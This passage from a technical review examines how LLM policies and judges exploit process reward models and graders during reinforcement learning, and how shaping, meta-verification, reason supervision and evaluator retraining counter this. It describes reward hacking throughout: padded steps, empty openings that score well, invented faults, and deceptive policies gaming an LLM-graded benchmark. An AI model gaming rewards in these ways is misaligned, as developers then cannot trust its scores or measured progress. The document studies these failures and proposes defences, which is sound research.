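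The improvement over outcome rewards is modest. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and by 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. About 70% of the smaller policy's gain came from one benchmark of AMC competition problems. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, reached 26.6% with the smaller policy.

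VeriGate's main weakness is that it relies on the PRM for the hardest problems. In the paper's measurements, the PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions scored low. On one of those sets, the smaller policy initially failed every attempt at 82.9% of the problems, so the PRM would have supplied most of the training signal.

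Nothing corrects the PRM in these cases. If its scores lead the policy to a right answer, the group becomes mixed and the answer key determines the rewards. If they lead to an exploit that never produces a right answer, the PRM still determines the rewards and keeps rewarding the exploit. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges even slight differences between the PRM's scores for wrong solutions.

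Like any sum of step scores, these sums favour long solutions. Step 1 is the same in the wrong solution to the pens problem and in its padded version, but its sum is 2.80 in the original and 4.70 in the padded version. If these two solutions were the whole group, the advantages of step 1 would be +0.53 and +1.98. The paper proves that adding a constant to every sum changes nothing, but a constant error in every step score does not cancel.

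A second PRM gave some evidence that VeriGate's policy exploited the first one less. The policy trained on the product of scores averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM used to train it and 0.03 from the Math-Shepherd PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs. The paper interprets this as better reasoning, but fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were right in this comparison, so the scores are clearer evidence of less overfitting to one PRM than of better mathematics.

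### Step rewards that cancel over a solution

*Potential-based shaping* also relies on an answer key, but it uses step scores on every problem. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 for reinforcement learning in general. Let $s_t$ be the partial solution after step $t$, and let the *potential* $\Phi(s_t)$ be any number assigned to it, such as an evaluator's estimate of the chance of success. The reward added to step $t$ is

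$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=1$ and a potential of zero for every finished solution, the rewards added to a three-step solution telescope:

$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\big(0-\Phi(s_2)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the problem statement alone is left, and it is the same for every solution. Suppose two policies each write a three-step solution to the pens problem, and the second makes the usual mistake of 45 ÷ 3 = 16 at step 2. The evaluator's estimates in this example are made up for illustration.

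| Solution | Potential at the start and after each step | Added rewards | Total added | Outcome reward | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.85, 0.90, 0.98, 0 | +0.05, +0.08, −0.98 | −0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.85, 0.90, 0.20, 0 | +0.05, −0.70, −0.20 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |

The mistake loses 0.70 at the step where it happens, but the totals still differ by exactly 1, the difference in outcome reward. If the evaluator had mistakenly given the wrong step 0.99, the added rewards would have been +0.05, +0.09 and −0.99, which again total −0.85. Progress scores have the same form. But if the trainer doesn't set the final potential to zero, it stays in the total, and the policy can earn reward by ending in a way the evaluator overrates.

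Most PRMs score steps directly, so their scores do not telescope. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt the idea by subtracting a solution's average step score from each of its scores:

$$F'_t=F_t-\bar F.$$

One method subtracts a solution's mean step score from each of its step scores. Scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.65, for example, become +0.35, −0.40 and +0.05. The rewards for every solution then add up to zero, so adding unnecessary steps cannot raise the total. A second method changes the step rewards only if a wrong solution has a higher total than a right one. It lowers the rewards for wrong solutions and raises the rewards for right solutions until no wrong solution has a higher total than a right one.

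Forbes and colleagues examined about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions in various subjects, with each step labelled +1 or −1. When the original step rewards were added to the outcome reward, 3.2% of the solutions were wrong but had the highest total reward for their question. Another 44.8% were right but had less than the highest total, though some of these may only have scored below longer right solutions. Both methods reduced these figures to zero by construction, so the test mainly shows that the incentive exists in real data. The study did not train a policy.

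However bad the evaluator is, shaping does not change which policies are best, so a policy that earns the highest possible outcome reward also earns the highest shaped reward. This guarantee does not cover how quickly training finds such a policy, and a misleading evaluator could make training slower than no evaluator at all. The guarantee also does not cover runs that stop early, as real runs do.

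Shaping also has no effect unless the trainer gives credit to individual steps. If GRPO first adds up each solution's rewards, shaping adds the same amount to every solution, and subtracting the group average removes it. Subtracting a solution's own average from its step scores also removes differences between solutions. If every step scores 0.9 in one solution and 0.1 in another, all the step rewards in both become zero.

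The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies is of little use when answers can't be checked. If another judge supplies the outcome reward, shaping preserves the policies that this judge scores highest, including any that exploit it.

### Checking the critic's criticisms

A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to grade proofs, a policy to write them and a *meta-verifier* to check the critic's work. All three started from versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion parameters. The critic lists the faults in a proof and then scores the proof as a whole, not step by step: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

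Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs in the same way. The critic's first reward depended on how close its score $s'$ was to the expert's score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward does not depend on the critic's reasons. If an expert gives a proof 0 for a missing case, the critic can also give it 0 for an algebra error that does not exist, and still earn the full reward. The meta-verifier therefore checks whether the faults in the critique are real and justify the score. It learned this from critiques that experts had graded. The critic's new reward was the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

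The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced both these quality figures and part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from critiques that suit the meta-verifier. Expert grades of the new critiques would have been better evidence.

Meta-verification works because checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. But if the evaluator reports no faults, the meta-verifier has nothing to check. It therefore mainly catches false alarms, and another check is needed to catch faults the evaluator missed.

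In training, the policy also had to follow each proof with its own review in the critic's format. Shao and colleagues had noticed that the policy tended to call its proofs correct even when the critic easily found errors. The critic's score for the proof counted for 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on whether the policy's own score matched the critic's and whether its review was sound. The next table assumes that the review gets full marks for soundness.

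| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault that the critic detects than for denying it. But if the critic wrongly scores a flawed proof 1, the policy gets a reward of 1.00 for rating its own proof perfect and at most 0.76 for rating it 0. The reward therefore trains the policy to agree with the critic, which is the same as honesty only when the critic is right.

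The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it wrote 64 initial proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own critic. The results are strong evidence that a critic no larger than the policy can help train it to a high level. The paper reports no policy trained without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed.

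### Supervising a judge's reasons

A judge rewarded only for its verdict, like a policy rewarded only for its final answer, can be right for bad reasons. Researchers at Alibaba studied this in judges that compare two whole answers, so their results don't cover judgments of individual steps.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge also gave. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same answer as the human expert. However, o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other answer left out the product's name, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the emoji.

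They then trained judges of 14 and 30 billion parameters with GRPO. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons, which was higher when reasons matching the annotators' came earlier in the judge's list. If an annotator made two points and the judge matched them with its first and third reasons, the score was (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Matching them with the second and third gave (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

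*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a different check, a separate 4-billion-parameter model called the *probe*. The judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, listed criteria, chose the better answer on each, and then gave an overall verdict. The probe was given the two answers and one criterion at a time, but never the overall verdict, so the verdict could not influence its decisions. The judge earned reward for agreeing with the probe as well as for the right verdict, and training also guided it towards good criteria.

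Both groups found that training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse.

| Measure of the judge's reasons | Before this training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' points that the judge also gave, general tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| The same, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Right decisions on single criteria (Chen and colleagues) | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

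In the last row, the accuracy of the overall verdict rose from 72.8% to 74.9% under verdict-only training, while the decisions behind it got worse. A developer who tracked only verdicts would have missed the decline. Wang and colleagues found that the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training. That share fell to almost zero when the reasons also counted.

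The studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because both used Qwen models and the same collection of human feedback. A low score in the first two rows does not mean the judge's other reasons were wrong, since a judge can notice valid points that the annotators left out.

Supervising the reasons also improved the verdicts, raising the 14-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% with verdict-only training to 82.9%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

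The evidence that better reasons make a judge a better source of reward is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with each kind of judge and tested it on Arena-Hard. Its creative-writing score was 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the other, while the difference on hard prompts was within the margin of error. But language models grade this benchmark, and the deceptive policies of Liu, Yu and colleagues scored about 90% on its creative-writing section. Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on their judges' preferences and got good results, but did not compare it with a policy trained on a verdict-only judge.

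The judge could also learn to exploit a fixed probe. Because it writes its own criteria, it could choose ones on which the probe is easy to predict, though the guidance towards good criteria probably limits this.

### Retraining the evaluator on new solutions

As training changes the policy, its solutions become unlike those the evaluator was trained on. Shao and colleagues therefore retrained their critic between rounds on the policy's latest proofs. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the human graders entirely.

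The critic reads each new proof many times. Whenever it reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times and decides by majority. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score pass this check, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault passes, the label is 1. The procedure discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts.

Suppose a single reading of a flawed proof finds a real fault 20% of the time, and the meta-verifier confirms 95% of real faults. If one confirmed report is enough to reject a proof, 16 independent readings would reject 97% of flawed proofs. Now suppose each reading of a sound proof reports a nonexistent fault 5% of the time. Without the meta-verifier, 16 readings would reject 56% of sound proofs. If the meta-verifier dismisses 90% of these false reports, the figure falls to 8%. A majority vote would catch far fewer flawed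 proofs, because most readings miss the fault.

The calculation fails for faults that the critic can never detect. All 16 readings then miss the fault, the proof gets a label of 1, and retraining makes the critic accept it with more confidence. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no figure for the agreement.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on the errors an evaluator of individual steps makes when it is retrained on labels that are always right. The evaluator sees one partial solution after another, accepts or rejects the latest step, and then learns the true label from an expert. The paper separately bounds the total number of false acceptances and false alarms, even if the solutions arrive in the worst possible order.

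Allowing even one false acceptance can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 rules of inference is invalid, and the evaluator has no information about which one. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject each rule until the expert approves it, which can cause 1,023 false alarms. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every rule until it wrongly accepts the invalid one, and it makes no mistakes after that.

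An external process evaluator can improve the results of a fixed model, the *generator*, by accepting or rejecting each step it proposes. After a rejection, the generator tries again. A generator that proposes a correct step half the time completes a ten-step solution only 0.1% of the time without the evaluator. With a perfect evaluator and up to ten tries per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

To train the evaluator, they run this process on one set of problems, have the expert label the steps that come up, and update the evaluator when it makes a mistake. Each update produces a new version. They test all versions on a second set of problems and keep one with low rates of both errors. Let $M_s$ be the largest possible number of false acceptances during training and $M_c$ the largest possible number of false alarms. For a chosen error level $\varepsilon$, the finished system outputs a wrong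 solution with probability at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{M_s}{M_s+M_c}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $M_s=1$ and $M_c=99$, that is 0.05%. The system gives up on at most about 5% of problems, plus those the generator cannot solve even with help. The number of training problems grows roughly in proportion to $(M_s+M_c)/\varepsilon$.

The evaluator must learn from situations that its own decisions create, so transcripts of a perfect evaluator are not enough. Suppose the generator writes 45 ÷ 3 = 15 and the evaluator wrongly rejects it. The generator might then try a strange step it would not otherwise have proposed. A perfect evaluator never makes this false alarm, so its transcripts contain no such steps, and an evaluator trained on them has not learned to reject them. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which training on $m$ transcripts leaves either a large false-alarm rate or a false-acceptance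 rate of at least about $d/m$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of possible evaluators. Interactive training reduces the false-acceptance rate to about $1/m$.

The assumptions are demanding. The expert must never err, and the set of possible evaluators must include one that agrees with the expert on every step. On most problems, the generator must have a reasonable chance of proposing a correct next step. The expert must also count a step as correct only if it makes progress. Otherwise, the evaluator could correctly accept an endless series of true remarks, much as Qwen's PRM accepted the sentence that announced a solution but never gave one.

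The generator also stays fixed, although it may react to rejections within a problem. If a policy kept changing, the limit on the total number of mistakes would still hold, because it covers solutions in any order. However, the low error rates on new problems would be lost, because each policy update changes the solutions being evaluated. No comparable limit is known for a PRM built on a large language model, so the theory supports labelling the policy's current output but does not establish how many labels are enough.

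### Testing an evaluator before and during training

No experiment has validated a complete testing procedure, but the results so far suggest the following one.

1. Before training, have the policy solve a random sample of the training problems, and have people mark the steps without seeing the evaluator's scores. Continue until they have found at least 100 wrong steps. A false-acceptance rate of 30% then has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, or more if the wrong steps come from only a few solutions.

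2. Calculate the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates separately for easy and hard problems, for short and long solutions, and for solutions with right answers. Apply the rule that will combine the step scores in training, and check $J$ for whole solutions too. Don't start if $J$ is close to zero on a large share of the problems, even if the average looks good.

3. Give the evaluator some known exploits, such as blank text, a true opening sentence with nothing after it, repeated steps, and a whole solution written as one step. If any of these scores as well as an honest attempt, change the reward first, for example by requiring a final answer.

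4. During training, label new solutions every 25 to 50 updates at first, because some policies collapsed within 50. Use a random sample to estimate the error rates and a separate sample of the highest-scoring solutions to look for exploits. If 300 random solutions contain no exploit, it could still be present in up to about 1% of the policy's output.

5. Compare the evaluator's average score with something it does not influence, such as an answer key on held-out problems or blind human grades. Track solution length, the number of steps and the drift from the reference copy as well. A second evaluator is useful as an alarm when its scores diverge from the first one's, but agreement is weak evidence, since all of Choudhury's reward models rose together while the agent got worse.

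6. Set the stopping rule in advance. Stop if the evaluator's score has risen over two checks in a row while the independent measure has fallen, if false acceptances among the highest-scoring solutions pass a chosen limit, or if solution length changes abruptly. If the independent measure is merely flat, a short run with the answer key, where one exists, can show whether the policy was able to learn from these problems at all.

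7. After stopping, return to the last version of the policy that passed the checks and add the newly labelled solutions to the evaluator's training data. Test the retrained evaluator on solutions that it has not trained on before resuming.
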